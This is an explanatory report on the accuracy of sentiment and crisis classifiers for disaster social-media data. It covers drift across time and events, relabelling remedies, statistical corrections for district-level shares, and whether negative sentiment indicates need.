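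For anyone building a dashboard, the study's most useful result is that classifiers label comments more accurately when they also see the parent post. "We know who is doing this" is ambiguous on its own, but under a report of a family forced from its home it is an accusation. Alim and colleagues trained four encoders twice, once on comments alone and once on each comment together with its parent post. Adding the parent post raised accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the best encoder, BanglaBERT, improved from 64.19 to 74.72 per cent. The gain probably matters most for replies and comment threads, since a post on X that starts a conversation has no parent.

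Prompted LLMs did about as well as the best encoder. GPT-4o-mini, given seven examples, reached 76.0 per cent. The best result, 78.4 per cent, came from a four-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on the comments. For comparison, a rule that called every comment negative would have been right on 47.6 per cent. The LLMs tested are small or older models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

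Sarcasm caused many of the errors. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma model classified the sarcastic comment "Ah, what a matter of pride!" as positive, though it was posted under a headline in which the prime minister said that a servant from her own house had become immensely rich. The model also classified "May Allah protect everyone", posted under a report of 13 flood deaths, as negative. The annotators had labelled this prayer positive because it expressed solidarity. Fine-tuning corrected both errors, but for the prayer that means only that the model learned this team's labelling rule.

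BanglaBERT also misclassified 57 per cent of the 2,177 neutral comments in an error analysis, usually as negative. Its average confidence across all types of error was 0.977, so discarding low-confidence labels would have removed few of the mistakes.

All these scores come from test sets that mix the five phases. For the time test, the researchers trained the encoders on comments from 5 July to 5 August and tested them on two later periods. BanglaBERT correctly classified 53.7 per cent of comments from 6–20 August and 54.8 per cent of those from the flood period, about 20 points below its score on the mixed test. Across the four encoders, macro-F1 fell by 19 to 28 points. If the flood test had the same mix of labels as the whole flood phase, labelling every comment negative would have been correct 56 per cent of the time, slightly more often than BanglaBERT. However, its macro-F1 would have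 been only 0.24, compared with BanglaBERT's 0.51.

The drop is severe, but the passing of time may not be the only cause. The first two phases contain 40,411 comments, whereas the encoders in the mixed test were trained on 139,581. Less training data would have lowered the scores even if nothing in Bangladesh had changed. The paper also doesn't state whether the encoders were given the parent posts in the time test. If they weren't, BanglaBERT's score should be compared with the 64.19 per cent it achieved on comments alone, and the fall is about 10 points instead of 20.

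The event was also an extreme case, because the fall of a government quickly changes whom people praise and blame. Comments on quota reform, the issue behind the protests, went from strongly positive to clearly negative between the third and fourth phases, while those on flood relief stayed comparatively steady. A classifier trained in the first week of an ordinary flood may therefore lose less accuracy by the third week.

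The paper's conclusion that public sentiment moved in jumps around major events is harder to accept. It compares phases using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and reports almost no difference (0.003) between the blackout and the flood. Yet the share of negative comments rose from 39 to 56 per cent between those two phases. Scoring each comment −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or +1 (positive) gives a d of about 0.39, the largest difference between any two phases.

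### The cost of time alone

An older experiment separates the effect of time from the effect of having less data. In *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2021) split the period covered by each collection of disaster tweets in half. They trained one BERT model on tweets from the first half only and another on the same number of tweets drawn from both halves, then tested both models on the same later tweets.

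The model trained on only the first half scored 6.5 F1 points lower on 22,000 tweets from Hurricane Sandy (81.2 against 87.7). The average loss was 4.4 points on a collection of 26 crises and 4.1 on HumAID. These classifiers sorted tweets by relevance or type of information. Sentiment may well shift faster, since people's mood about a flood changes while tweets about it stay relevant. Still, if a gap of a few days or weeks lowers F1 by 4 to 7 points when the amount of data is equal, much of the Bangladesh drop probably had another cause.

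### The next hurricane and the next earthquake

Results vary much more when a classifier is tested on a new disaster. Padhee, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis*, trained a RoBERTa model on 966 tweets about Hurricane Dorian (2019) to decide whether a tweet was "informative". The model classified 88 per cent of other Dorian tweets correctly, compared with 82 per cent of tweets from floods in Sri Lanka, 60 per cent from Hurricane Maria and 54 per cent from Hurricane Harvey.

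Surprisingly, a hurricane classifier did better on a flood in Sri Lanka than on two other hurricanes, partly because the annotators used different definitions. For Dorian, a tweet counted as informative only if it was about people asking for humanitarian help or about help being on its way. The other tweets came from an existing collection with its own labels, and one tweet labelled informative there was an advertisement for a top called "Irma". The model classified it as uninformative, which was correct under the Dorian definition but counted as an error. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from the difference in definitions, but the paper doesn't show how much.

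Imran, Mitra and Srivastava (2016) ran a larger test in *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages*. For each new earthquake or flood, they trained a classifier on earlier disasters of the same kind, then added labels from the new disaster. The classifier sorted tweets into six types of information, and the table gives its F1 scores.

| New disaster | Earlier disasters only | With labels from the new one |
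|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica earthquake, 2012 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Guatemala earthquake, 2012 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Bohol earthquake, 2013 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Nepal earthquake, 2015 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Queensland floods, 2013 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Alberta floods, 2013 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Manila floods, 2013 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Colorado floods, 2013 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sardinia floods, 2013 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Labels from the new disaster improved the classifier every time, and in Nepal they turned a useless classifier into a good one. But the scores in the right-hand column have the same weakness as any test within one event, and they required 70 per cent of that event's labelled tweets (almost 2,000 for Nepal). The labelling may also partly explain the Nepal score of 0.15, because the collection mixed labels from volunteers and paid crowd workers, and the Nepal labels probably came from volunteers.

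Adding training data from past disasters can make a classifier worse. A classifier trained only on tweets from the Queensland floods scored 0.61 on the Alberta floods, but adding tweets from floods in the Philippines lowered its score to 0.40. Imran and colleagues recommend using a small test set from the new disaster to check each old dataset, and leaving out any that lowers the score.

Their classifier relied on single words and pairs of words, so it was unlikely to handle unfamiliar wording well. Fine-tuned encoders are first trained on more general language and seem to work better on new disasters. Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, trained BERT on earlier disasters and tested it on separate, later ones. Its macro-F1 was 68.6 on HumAID, but only 51.8 and 50.4 on two other collections. As a rough comparison, another team trained a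 similar encoder separately on each of ten HumAID disasters, using that disaster's own labels, and averaged 67.8. The two tests covered different events, so they can't show that training on past disasters works as well as training on current labels, but a model trained on many past disasters may come close.

Seeberger and colleagues also found signs of the shortcuts described above. Plain BERT did best on the disasters it was trained on, but their corrected version did better on new ones. Plain BERT seemed to give too much weight to the names, hashtags and casualty figures of the old events.

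### Other hazards and other languages

Emotion is close to sentiment, and an emotion classifier trained on one kind of disaster can do worse on another kind than a classifier with no disaster training. *Detecting Perceived Emotions in Hurricane Disasters* (2020) introduced 15,000 labelled tweets from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, and found a similar mix of emotions in all three storms, which is encouraging for using a classifier from one hurricane in the next. *Emotion analysis and detection during COVID-19* (2021) trained models on those hurricane tweets and tested them on tweets about the pandemic. They did worse than models trained on ordinary Reddit comments, and worse than a simple word list, apparently because people express fear of a storm and fear of a virus quite differently.

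The results for humanitarian categories are also weak. A classifier that Imran and colleagues trained on the Bohol earthquake in the Philippines scored 0.26 on floods in the same country. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 20 labelled earthquake tweets per category, plus thousands of unlabelled ones (*Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Learning for Fine-Grained Disaster Tweet Classification*). Its macro-F1 was 63.1 on other earthquake tweets and 47.8 on flood tweets.

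Classifiers transfer much better to new disasters when the task is simpler. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* tested classifiers that labeled tweets only as related or unrelated to a crisis, using separate events for training and testing. For English earthquake tweets, training on floods and explosions gave an F1 of 0.89, while training on other earthquakes gave 0.84. The first training set was three times as large, which may explain its higher score. The results suggest that an agency can reuse its relevance filter in a new kind of disaster with more confidence than its sentiment classifier.

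Language matters similarly. On that simple task, a classifier trained on English tweets about floods and explosions scored 0.86 on Spanish earthquake tweets that had been machine-translated into English. One trained on Spanish earthquake tweets, of which there were far fewer, scored 0.83. On the harder six-way task, Imran and colleagues found that training on Italian tweets helped with Spanish ones but hurt a classifier for the Bohol earthquake, where people mostly wrote in English. Removing the Italian earthquake tweets from the training data raised the AUROC for Bohol from 0.68 to 0.76.

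LLMs have not removed the gap in performance between languages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) tested LLMs and translation systems on crisis text and found that their performance varied widely by language. Every model family did very badly at translating from English into Ganda and Tigrinya. An agency that works in such a language needs to test the model in that language, even if it does well in English.

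### How much the remedies help

The most reliable remedy is to label some posts from the new disaster, and the first few labels help most. When Zou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on wildfire tweets in seven categories, accuracy was 37 per cent with one labelled tweet per category, 54 with five and 71 with fifty. At fifty per category, a three-label sentiment classifier would need 150 labelled posts, but if only one post in ten is positive, someone would have to read about 500 to find 50 positive ones.

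Semi-supervised learning supplements a small number of labelled posts with unlabelled ones. In self-training, the simplest form, a model learns from the human labels, labels the remaining posts, and trains again on its most confident labels. With five labels per category, CrisisMatch, a more elaborate version by Zou and colleagues, raised accuracy by 9.5 points on wildfires and about 12 on earthquakes, but with fifty labels the gain was less than two points.

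Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to supply the extra labels in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*. In their best method for very small sets, two small models learn from these labels and from each other. The table shows average macro-F1 on ten HumAID disasters, by number of human labels per category.

| Method | 5 labels | 10 labels | 25 labels | 50 labels |
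|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.423 | 0.517 | 0.563 | 0.606 |
| Self-training | 0.448 | 0.548 | 0.625 | 0.655 |
| Two models guided by GPT-4o | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.645 |

Almost all the benefit at five labels came from GPT-4o. Without its labels, the two models scored 0.396, worse than the human labels alone. GPT-4o itself, with no examples, scored 0.641, higher than every figure in the table except the last two for fifty labels. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily better. The main reason to train a small model is the cost of running an LLM on every post. Ativo and colleagues estimate about $36 and less than an hour of computing for each new disaster.

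These experiments did not measure sentiment, and their results are probably somewhat better than an agency would get on the first day of a disaster. Both studies used unlabelled tweets from the whole event, while an agency would have only that day's posts. HumAID has also been public since 2021, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of its tweets, which can't happen with a new flood.

Another remedy hides the details that belong to one event. Seeberger and colleagues replaced about half of the names, hashtags and numbers in the training posts with a blank, so that "Twelve homes destroyed on Mill Road" might become "(blank) homes destroyed on (blank)". This alone added 0.5 to 2.5 points of macro-F1 on new disasters. Their full method also trains a second, smaller model on those details alone. It blends the two models' predictions during training to reduce the main model's reliance on the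 details, then discards the smaller model. The full method added 2.1 to 4.4 points. It needs no labels from the new disaster, so an agency can prepare it in advance, but the gain is small compared with what labels can bring.

The obvious way to handle changes within one disaster is to retrain the classifier as the disaster goes on. The experiment by Pramanick and colleagues indicates how much this could help, since replacing some early labels with the same number of later ones improved results by 4 to 7 points. They also tried to do without later labels by training BERT to ignore clues about when a tweet was written. This added 1.4 points on Sandy, but it beat plain BERT in only 10 of the 26 smaller crises and 4 of the 19 in HumAID. Adding the date to each tweet lowered the Sandy result by almost 11 points.

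Software can also check for signs that a classifier is failing. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 23.4 per cent on COVID-19 posts at the most uncertain moments. It proposes warning signs that need no new labels, such as unstable confidence or more frequent switches in predicted sentiment. These take little computation, but a real change in public mood could also trigger them. A classifier like BanglaBERT, which was confident even when wrong, might fail without triggering them.

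### A check for the first day

An agency can find out within hours whether its classifier has failed badly. It needs two people who know the area and its language, and labelling rules written before the disaster. The sample sizes here are suggestions, chosen so that the check fits into a working day.

1. Draw 300 posts at random from those that passed the relevance filter, spread over the hours since the disaster began. Remove copies first, so that the same text can't end up in both training and test sets. Keep the parent post with every reply.
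2. Have both people label all 300 separately, then settle their disagreements and record kappa. At four posts a minute, the labelling takes each of them an hour and a quarter. If they often disagree, the rules need work before anyone blames the software.
3. Lock away 200 of the posts as a test set. Use the other 100 to adjust prompts and cut-offs or to train a model.
4. Run every available classifier on the test set, including a prompted LLM and a rule that always gives the most common label. Compare macro-F1, sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy.
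5. If the usual classifier does badly, adapt it with the 100 spare posts or switch to the one that did best. Test any old training data in the same way before adding it.
6. Label 100 new posts the next day, and again whenever the situation changes, for example when the water recedes or the power returns. Check the classifier on these before trusting a change in the trend.

A test set of 200 posts can reveal only large failures. If the true accuracy is 75 per cent, the measured figure will usually fall within six points of it, so a drop to 54 per cent, as in Bangladesh, would be obvious. The estimate of sensitivity is much less certain. If 40 of the posts are negative, a measured sensitivity of 70 per cent could easily be 14 points too high or too low, and the agency would have to label more posts to get a more precise figure.

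If no classifier clearly beats the constant rule, the agency can use the hand labels directly that day. When 40 of 200 randomly chosen posts are negative, the negative share of the whole collection is probably between 14 and 26 per cent. This estimate is too rough for mapping single streets, but it doesn't depend on a model trained on another disaster.

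## How do errors on single posts add up to a wrong figure for a district?

Misses and false alarms push a sentiment reading in opposite directions, so the reading can be nearly right even when many of the labels are wrong. The invented classifier in the Hartwell table missed 6 of the 20 negative posts but wrongly labelled 9 others negative, so it counted 23 negative posts, three too many.

Because opposite errors cancel out, a more accurate classifier can give a worse figure for a district. Suppose 20 of a district's 100 posts are negative, and a classifier misses 10 of them but wrongly labels 10 others negative. It judges 80 posts correctly, and its figure of 20 per cent negative is exactly right. If an update removes the false alarms but not the misses, the classifier judges 90 posts correctly, but its figure falls to 10 per cent. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric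 Content Analysis for Social Science*, warned that a method can label a high share of documents correctly and still give hugely biased proportions. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, add that the bias can grow even as accuracy rises.

### The formula

Two groups of posts make up the reading. One is the truly negative posts that the classifier catches, which are the true negative share multiplied by the sensitivity. The other is the false alarms, which are the share of all other posts multiplied by 1 minus the specificity. So:

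reading = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

For Hartwell, this gives 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.1125 × 0.80, or 0.23.

This classifier would label 11 per cent of posts negative in a town that had no negative posts, and 70 per cent in a town where every post was negative, so the full range of 0 to 100 shrinks to 59 points. If Hartwell's true share tripled from 20 to 60 per cent, the measured share would only double, from 23 to 47. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected share is too high below a certain point and too low above it. For the Hartwell classifier that point is a true share of 27 per cent, so a map based on its uncorrected results would overstate distress in the calmest towns and understate it in the most distressed ones.

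Collecting more posts doesn't correct the error, because the formula doesn't include the number of posts. With 100,000 posts in the same proportions, the reading would settle within about 0.3 points of 23 per cent, which is still wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested this on several real tasks, and the ranges that treated machine predictions as correct missed the true value every time.

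### Two districts in the wrong order

The error does the most damage when it differs between places. In this invented example, people in District B write in a dialect that the classifier often misclassifies.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| True negative share | 30% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Negative posts caught | 25.5% | 19.25% |
| False alarms | 7% | 9.75% |
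| Reading | 32.5% | 29% |

District B has more negative posts but a lower figure, so an official who relies on the figures sends help to the wrong district.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (reading + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For District A, the formula gives (0.325 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.75, or 30 per cent, and for District B it gives (0.29 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.40, or 35 per cent. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests.

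Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to a survey of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa, 12 of whom had tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. A relief agency that measures a classifier's specificity on a few dozen posts would have the same problem.

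### When the correction fails

The correction needs error rates from the same place and disaster. If an analyst applies District A's rates to District B, the estimate is (0.29 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.75, or 25 per cent. That is further from the truth than the uncorrected 29 per cent, and it widens the gap between the districts in the wrong direction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this, in which an LLM graded the answers of two other models, Gemma and Qwen, to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95 per cent range of 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, just as the classifier is much worse with posts in District B's dialect.

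Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each group and comparing the results. Here the values are 0.75 and 0.40, and 200 hand-labelled posts from each district would be enough to show that the difference is real. Even when the difference is small, using the same correction for both groups can give a misleading comparison. On maths questions, Fiedler's check showed no clear difference between the models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were almost level.

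The same sum shows how close a classifier is to chance. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70 labels 30 per cent of posts negative in every district, whatever people write. The sum is then zero, and the correction fails because it divides by the sum. If the sum is 0.1, a one-point error in the reading becomes a ten-point error in the corrected figure. The correction can also give an impossible result, as when a reading of 8 per cent with District A's error rates gives a corrected share of −2.7 per cent. A result slightly below zero can be due to chance, but one far below zero means that the error rates don't fit the posts.

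Error rates are also specific to each classifier. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), some LLMs label too leniently and others lean towards neutral, so changing models halfway through a project can reverse its conclusion. The correction also doesn't fix a bad definition, as *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues about text classification in general. If the annotators' rules call every prayer positive, the corrected figure will be a better estimate of how many posts fit those rules, which is the wrong quantity to measure.

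### Estimating the share without counting labels

Hopkins and King proposed estimating the share of posts in a category directly, without classifying each post. In a simplified version that uses one word, "pump" might occur in 30 per cent of hand-labelled negative posts and 5 per cent of the others. If it occurs in 15 per cent of a new collection, the estimated negative share is 40 per cent, because 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.15. The real method compares many combinations of words at once.

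Direct estimation can work even where a classifier would do badly, because it doesn't require knowing which posts are negative. But it relies on people continuing to use words in the same way. If residents later thank the council for its new pumps, the word "pumps" will no longer indicate a complaint. Jerzak and colleagues identify such changes as a weakness of the method, along with categories whose language is too similar.

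Other methods keep the classifier and adjust its output. The largest test on tweets is in Moreo and Sebastiani's *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020). They used 11 collections of tweets labelled positive, neutral or negative, and drew 5,775 samples of 100 tweets from each, varying the mix of labels from sample to sample. An earlier comparison tested each method on only one sample per collection, which they liken to testing a classifier on 11 documents.

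| Method | Average error per label |
|---|---|
| Counting the labels | 11.0 points |
| Averaging the classifier's probabilities | 13.2 points |
| Correcting the counts for error rates | 8.0 points |
| Correcting the averaged probabilities | 6.5 points |
| Re-estimating shares and probabilities in turn | 6.6 points |

The last method averages the classifier's probabilities to estimate the shares. It then uses Bayes' rule to recalculate each probability as if the training data had contained those shares, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. The experiment included extreme mixes, such as samples with no neutral tweets, so simple counting may do better on an ordinary day.

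All the samples also came from the same collections as the training tweets, so only the mix of labels changed. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most such methods under this kind of change and paid much less attention to other kinds. Those other kinds include new dialects and words that change meaning. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the example of estimating opinion in one region with training data from another.

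### Adding a small hand-labelled sample

The safer course is to hand-label a random sample of the district's own posts and use the machine labels to sharpen the result. Prediction-powered inference does this:

estimate = hand-labelled share in the sample + weight × (machine share of all posts − machine share in the sample)

Suppose the classifier labels 29 per cent of 10,000 posts from District B negative. In a random sample of 200, people label 72 posts negative (36 per cent) and the classifier labels 60 (30 per cent). The original method takes the human share and adds the difference between the two classifier shares, with a weight of 1, which gives 36 + (29 − 30), or 35 per cent. Even a large classifier bias drops out, because it affects both classifier shares equally. A weight of 0 would ignore the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight that should give the most precise estimate,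 and finds that the result is essentially never worse than using hand labels alone.

The next table shows 95 per cent margins of error, in percentage points, for the two districts, calculated with the standard variance formulas. The calculations assume 200 hand-labelled posts in each district and enough machine-labelled posts to make their sampling error negligible.

| Method | District A | District B |
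|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±6.4 | ±6.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±5.9 | ±14.3 |
| Prediction-powered, weight of 1 | ±4.7 | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±4.3 | ±6.0 |

In District A the classifier is worth having, because it cuts the margin by a third. In District B it adds very little, and an agency that used the Rogan-Gladen correction would do far worse than one that threw the machine labels away. (Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 hand labels narrow the whole range to less than ten points. But the corrected share in that example is zero, and they cut off the part of the range below zero, so it is a poor guide to a district at 30 per cent.)

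Even the best method can't rank these two districts reliably, because the true difference between them is five points and the margin of error on the measured difference is about 7.4. It would take roughly 440 hand labels in each district to bring the margin below five points.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the hand-labelled posts have a different mix of labels from the posts being measured, whereas prediction-powered inference assumes that both sets come from the same source. Their preference makes sense if an agency has only last week's labels and good reason to think the error rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice if the agency has labelled a fresh random sample of posts from the district.

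Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning, in which the analyst sets each post's chance of being hand-labelled in advance. A correction from a post with one chance in ten then counts ten times. This lets an agency check more of the doubtful posts without skewing the result. On four collections of short texts, one of them on sentiment, both methods were more accurate on average than a small set of expert labels alone. The design-based method was usually the better one, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone. The researchers started at 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable below that. They were estimating relationships between variables, which is harder than estimating a single share, so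 a sentiment reading may need fewer labels.

### Districts with few posts

A perfect classifier would still leave sampling error, which arises because the posts collected are only some of those that residents might have written. In a village where none of 12 posts is negative, the dashboard shows 0 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the upper limit for such cases, which they worked out for drug trials with no side effects. If the true share is p, the chance that 12 independent posts all turn out not to be negative is (1 − p)¹². Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

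p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

The true share could still be about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Zeros do occur, as in the California towns with no negative training posts.

If a classifier supplied the labels, the zero is even weaker evidence. With District B's sensitivity of 0.55, the limit rises to 40 per cent, and that assumes the classifier never raises a false alarm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM that checked AI agents' conversations for faults and missed most kinds of fault. The LLM flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that, without human labels, such a zero puts no limit on the true rate.

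Small samples can also make villages look different when they are not. If 100 villages each had 12 posts and a true negative share of 20 per cent, by chance alone about seven would show no negative posts and another seven would show 42 per cent or more. On a map, these 14 would appear to be the calmest and the most distressed villages, but the next day's posts would probably put different villages at the extremes.

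### Copies

The usual margins of error are valid only if each post is a separate piece of evidence. In a 2017 study of Ireland's marriage referendum, *Integrating sentiment and social structure to determine preference alignments*, 68 per cent of 499,642 tweets were retweets, 27 per cent were original and the rest were replies.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is:

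design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × similarity within groups

Dividing the number of posts by the design effect gives the number of independent posts that would be equally informative. If 100 posts consist of 20 texts with five copies each, the similarity within each group is 1, the design effect is 5, and the 100 posts are as informative as 20 independent ones. If 20 per cent of the posts are negative, the margin of error on that share grows from about ±8 percentage points to ±18. Posts that are similar but not identical have a smaller effect. If each group of five instead consists of people reacting to the same news report, with a similarity of 0.5, the 100 posts are as informative as 33 independent ones.

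Classifier errors come in groups, because a classifier that misreads a sarcastic post will usually misread every copy of it. Analysts can allow for this grouping, and for uncertainty in the classifier's error rates, by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, drew whole papers at random instead of single pairs. It also varied the sensitivity and specificity at random within their uncertainty and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the range. For disaster posts, the analyst would draw whole groups of copies, or all of one account's posts together.

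### Asking an LLM how sure it is

Another approach is to have an LLM rate the uncertainty of each post. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, tested this on tweets from six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021. The tweets reported damage, casualties and needs, not sentiment. They gave a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model each tweet with an impact estimate from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that predicts deaths and losses from the strength of the shaking. The model rated how plausible the tweet was, from 1 to 5, and its confidence in that rating, from 0 to 100. The researchers ran it three times per tweet at different temperatures and averaged the ratings.

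They then split the tweets into four groups by high or low plausibility and high or low confidence, and had the model write a report from each group. An analyst could brief colleagues from the group with high plausibility and high confidence, and send someone to check the tweets with high plausibility but low confidence.

The plausibility ratings covered the whole scale. The confidence ratings ran from about 20 to 100 but clustered at 100, consistent with earlier findings that LLMs are overconfident. The reports differed in some earthquakes and hardly at all in others. Douglas and colleagues measured the spread of the ratings by entropy and found it above zero for every earthquake. Treating all tweets alike gives zero, but random ratings would also score above zero.

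Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the plausible tweets were true or whether the reports would help anyone. They also give an example of how the method could mislead. In March 2025, an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise in distant Bangkok, where there was little other structural damage. A true report of the collapse might have looked implausible next to a regional estimate. The size of the test is also unclear, since the abstract mentions over 200,000 tweets but the counts for the six earthquakes add up to 28,681.

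For a sentiment reading, such ratings could help someone decide which posts to check first. They can't provide a margin of error, because a confidence rating of 90 doesn't mean the model is right nine times in ten.

### What to print beside the figure

Fiedler's checklist for LLM grading asks for the method of correction, the error rates, and a range with an explanation of what it covers. Adapted to District B, with invented counts of texts and accounts, it might look like this:

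| Item | District B |
|---|---|
| Negative share | 36%, probably between 30% and 42% |
| What the range covers | Uncertainty from the hand-labelled sample only |
| Uncorrected machine share | 29% |
| Posts | 10,000 posts, 6,200 different texts, 4,100 accounts |
| Hand labels | 200, drawn at random from the same district and day |
| Sensitivity | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.67) |
| Specificity | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.91) |
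| Method | Prediction-powered, weight 0.44 |
| Classifier | Name, version and date of last change |
| Compared with District A | No clear difference |

Most officials will read only the first and last lines, so those should be on the map itself. The comparison between districts needs its own calculation, because the ranges for two districts can overlap even when the difference between them is clear. A district with too few posts should be grey and show the number of posts, because a zero in the colour for "calm" would suggest that someone had measured the mood there.

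Labelling 200 posts in each of 29 cities would take two people about 24 hours each at four posts a minute. An agency that can't spare that time could group districts that share a language and dialect, check the error rates on a smaller sample from each district, and publish one figure for the whole group.

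## Does a negative reading show where people need help?

The share of a district's posts that are negative measures the tone in which people write, not how much help they need. A family may ask for a boat in one calm, polite sentence while someone two hundred miles away writes angrily about the government. Relief guided by this measure can therefore go to the wrong place even if the classifier labels every post correctly.

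### The case for following complaints

In their 2018 study of Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, Alam and colleagues argued that negative posts reflect people's needs, at least once a storm is under way. They found that much of the early negativity was swearing at the storm or at ruined plans. During the event, it came mainly from problems that the authorities had ignored or were slow to fix, such as power cuts and shortages of food and drinking water. An agency that monitored sentiment in real time could therefore notice problems affecting many people and direct its efforts towards them.

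People without water do complain, and they can post a complaint in seconds. Watching for any complaint also has an advantage over searching for a fixed list of needs, because some problems are hard to foresee. On 2 October 2017, for example, one of the main topics in the Maria tweets was a truck drivers' strike that was delaying donated goods in Puerto Rico.

However, Alam and colleagues found the strike with topic modelling, which groups words that often occur together, not with the sentiment classifier. They used the same method to find stories about a mattress-shop owner who had opened his stores to Harvey evacuees, and a paramedic who had reportedly worked six days without a break and might be deported. People probably posted many angry tweets about the paramedic, but none that would help a relief agency decide where to go.

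The study doesn't compare sentiment with records of outages, shortages or deliveries. Its results also suggest that the sentiment labels were a poor guide to changing needs. Negative was the most common label on every day of all three hurricanes, while tweets about damage increased towards the middle of each storm and tweets about donations became more common over time.

### Comparisons with damage and aid

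The best-known evidence that social media can reveal damage comes from research on Hurricane Sandy, but it concerns the number of posts, not their sentiment. *Performance of Social Network Sensors during Hurricane Sandy* (Kryvasheyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2015) did find that emotional responses to the storm followed an easily recognisable pattern, and proposed using "sentiment sensing" to detect and locate disasters. A 2016 study by the same team, *Rapid Assessment of Disaster Damage Using Social Media Activity*, compared 50 US metropolitan areas. It found that people in areas closer to Sandy's path tweeted more about the hurricane, and that tweets per person correlated strongly with the cost of the damage per person. The team found the same in a wide range of other disasters.

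The number of posts can rise with the damage while the negative share stays the same. Suppose a storm destroys twice as many homes in Hartwell as in the next town, and Hartwell's residents post twice as many complaints, prayers and thank-yous. Hartwell then has twice as many posts but the same negative share. A dashboard that shows only shares omits the number of posts, which has better evidence behind it.

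A more recent comparison, in *DisImpact*, is less convincing than it first appears because it doesn't measure sentiment. *DisImpact* used an LLM to sort posts into ten kinds of disaster impact, five of them "social", such as distress, blame, and assistance and recovery. It then calculated a weekly index by multiplying each category's share of the posts by a weight that rises with the total number of posts. A post about volunteers rebuilding a school therefore raises the social index just as a post about grief does.

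The researchers compared the social index for the 2024 hurricanes with recovery funding from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). For the 2025 California wildfires, they compared the physical index with satellite measurements of fire intensity. The table shows rank correlations, which are +1 if the weeks fall in the same order on both measures and −1 if the order is reversed. The researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to three weeks.

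| Shift in weeks | Hurricanes: social index and FEMA funding | Wildfires: physical index and fire intensity |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| −2 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| 0 | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| +1 | −0.53 | −0.55 |
| +2 | −0.55 | 0.53 |
| +3 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

The 0.44 correlation may be due to chance, though the paper interprets it as evidence that posts reveal community needs three weeks before FEMA's money arrives. Three months of weekly figures give at most 13 pairs to compare, and with so few, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The paper also tests seven shifts, which makes one such result more likely. In the wildfire column, the correlation changes sign with each extra week of shift from 0 to +3, which looks more like noise than a stable relationship.

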